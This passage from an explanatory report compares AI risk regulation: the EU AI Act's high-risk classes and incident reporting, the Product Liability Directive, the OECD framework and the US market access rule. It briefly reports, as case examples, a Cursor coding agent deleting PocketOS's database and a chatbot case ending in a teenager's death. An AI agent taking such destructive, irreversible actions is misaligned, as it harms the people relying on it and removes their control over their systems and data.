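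The other route depends on use. An annex lists uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so an AI system like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal would normally count as high-risk even though it controls nothing physical. Share trading is not on the list. A listed system can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does only a narrow preparatory task and doesn't profile people.

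Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission defines as the use the provider intends, including its "specific context and conditions of use". The same language model can therefore be high-risk in a product that ranks job applicants but not in one that suggests recipes. The Act also takes account of who is affected by banning some systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age or disability.

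The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared on 24 July, and National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use;
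- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
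- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for virtual settings. If a high-risk system wrongly cancelled a prescription and the patient died, the death would count even though a pharmacist and a doctor stood between the output and the patient.

The draft guidance narrows some of these categories. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a disruption is serious if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and irreversible if, for example, essential data such as patient records can't be restored. Destroyed data therefore counts only if the disruption also threatens life or physical safety. A breach of rights must be significant and large-scale, so wrongly refusing one person a loan would probably not qualify.

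Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* says that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers of high-risk systems. It would therefore probably not have covered the Cursor agent that deleted PocketOS's database, however much damage the agent caused. Freshfields notes that providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This covers some harm that the list of high-risk uses misses, but only for the largest models.

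### What victims can claim

The AI Act regulates systems mainly before they do harm, while the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) deals with compensation afterwards. The directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, and products marketed earlier stay under a 1985 directive. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

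Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for harmful behaviour that a system learns after sale. A court can presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult, for instance because the claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings.

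Three kinds of damage qualify. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. A doctor must certify the psychological condition, and it must affect the person's general state of health, so ordinary distress after a rude chatbot reply does not qualify. The second is damage to property, except property used only for work. The third is the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, including the cost of recovering the data.

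If an AI tool wiped somebody's family photographs and a specialist charged €800 to recover them, the owner could claim the €800 under the Directive. If the owner could download the photographs again for free, there would usually be nothing to claim. The Directive excludes data used even partly for work, although it covers property used partly for work. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing it as covering data "not used exclusively for professional purposes". PocketOS could not have claimed, because only natural persons can.

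The Directive leaves out much of the harm in the virtual cases. Pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't create liability under it by themselves, though other laws may provide a remedy. An investor who overpaid $900 for a share because of a faulty trading program would have no claim under the Directive, and neither would a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

It is less clear how courts will treat a chatbot's words, because software is a product but information is not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous answer is information too. A claimant could reply that the software is defective because it produces such answers.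 The claimant's argument seems better when the same fault keeps producing dangerous answers.

### National laws

EU countries must pass national laws to carry out a directive, and many were late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 countries as started, and 13 as having reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published even a draft by early December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

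The delay matters to victims because they generally can't use a directive against a private company. Until their country writes it into national law, they depend on how broadly the courts there can interpret the older law. National wording also varies. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect, which makes claims easier there.

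EU directives no longer bind Britain, but in October 2026 its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products. The commission's final report is likely to come in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

### Classifying the whole context

In 2022, the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems. It describes each system along five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, the AI model, and the task and output. An assessor records who uses the system and how skilled they are, who else it affects, how widely it is used, and whether it serves a critical function.

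One of the framework's questions is whether the people affected can opt out, which is central to the sociotechnical view. An assessor using the framework would rate Watson's advice to doctors differently from Michigan's fraud accusations, even if both systems ran on the same software.

The framework doesn't turn these answers into a risk level or impose any duties. This makes it flexible, since nobody has to decide in advance how to weigh the vulnerability of users against their number. But a company can answer every question and still not know whether it may release its product.

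### The market access rule

US financial regulators took nearly the opposite approach and wrote narrow rules about connections to exchanges. The SEC cited the increased speed and automation of trading when it proposed its market access rule in January 2010. The final rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether its orders come from a person, a fixed program or a learning system.

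The broker must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The SEC explained that the checks had to be automatic and act before an order reached the exchange. This ended "naked" access, in which a customer's orders reached the market without the broker checking them.

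Knight Capital built up unwanted positions at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a $2 million limit that could block orders would have stopped the buildup in about a second.

The EU's 2017 rules for trading algorithms are more specific about timing. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Firms must also test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

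These rules mostly apply firm by firm, so they do little about how programs at different firms react to one another. Each order from the selling program in the Flash Crash looked ordinary on its own, so a limit on mistaken orders would probably not have blocked them.

### Which cases each rule would reach

The table applies the rules to earlier cases as if each rule had been in force there.

| Case | ISO 26262 | AI Act's high-risk rules | Product liability | Market access rule |
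|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash | Barely: no malfunction | Mostly left to vehicle law | Yes, for the injuries | No |
| Knight's trading loss | No | No | No: financial loss | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | No | Yes, if the system counts as AI | No: mainly financial loss | No |
| Chatbot and a suicidal teenager | No | Not a listed use | Possibly | No |

No single rule reaches all four cases, and the chatbot case has the least certain cover, even though it ended in a death.

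### The dispute over how to sort systems

Rules based on physical injury are clear because engineers can measure a car's speed or a robot's contact force, and two teams can check each other's results. Critics object that these rules don't cover a program that ruins thousands of families without physically injuring anyone. Safety engineers can answer that they have no special skill in judging debt or discrimination, and that adding such harms to the severity scale would make the ratings less consistent. Leaving financial harm to financial regulators is reasonable, but the engineers' answer fails when no other regulator covers the harm, as may happen with a companion chatbot.

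Rules based on use reach more of these harms, but people can use general-purpose systems in ways that providers and lawmakers didn't anticipate. An employer might rank job applicants with an ordinary chatbot whose provider never intended that use. Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list. These provisions help more in law than in practice, because a small employer that becomes a "provider" in this way can't inspect or retrain the model and may not know that its duties have changed.

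A rule can also depend on who is affected, for example by setting stricter limits for products that children use. Companies object that they often don't know who is using a product, and that finding out means collecting more personal data. The Product Liability Directive avoids much of this problem because its test is what use a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, including the behaviour of children and of machine operators who lose concentration. Uber, for example, had reason to foresee inattentive operators because it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban. But this test protects groups better than individuals, since a company can expect some users to be suicidal without knowing which ones.

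Rules based on structure fit the way failures spread, but there is no agreed unit for measuring coupling. Even the market access rule relies on controls that are "reasonably designed". Supporters of structural rules can reply that regulators don't need to measure coupling, because they can limit the size, speed and number of a program's actions, and an inspector can easily check whether a limit exists. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms' failures to set order limits and capital thresholds. These findings partly support the reply, because a missing limit is a clear violation. It is much harder to judge whether an existing limit is low enough.

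This approach works well in share trading because every order has to pass through a broker, so regulators can set limits there. AI agents' actions on the internet don't all pass through a single point. A hosting company can set limits for its own customers, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, but only after an agent had deleted PocketOS's database.
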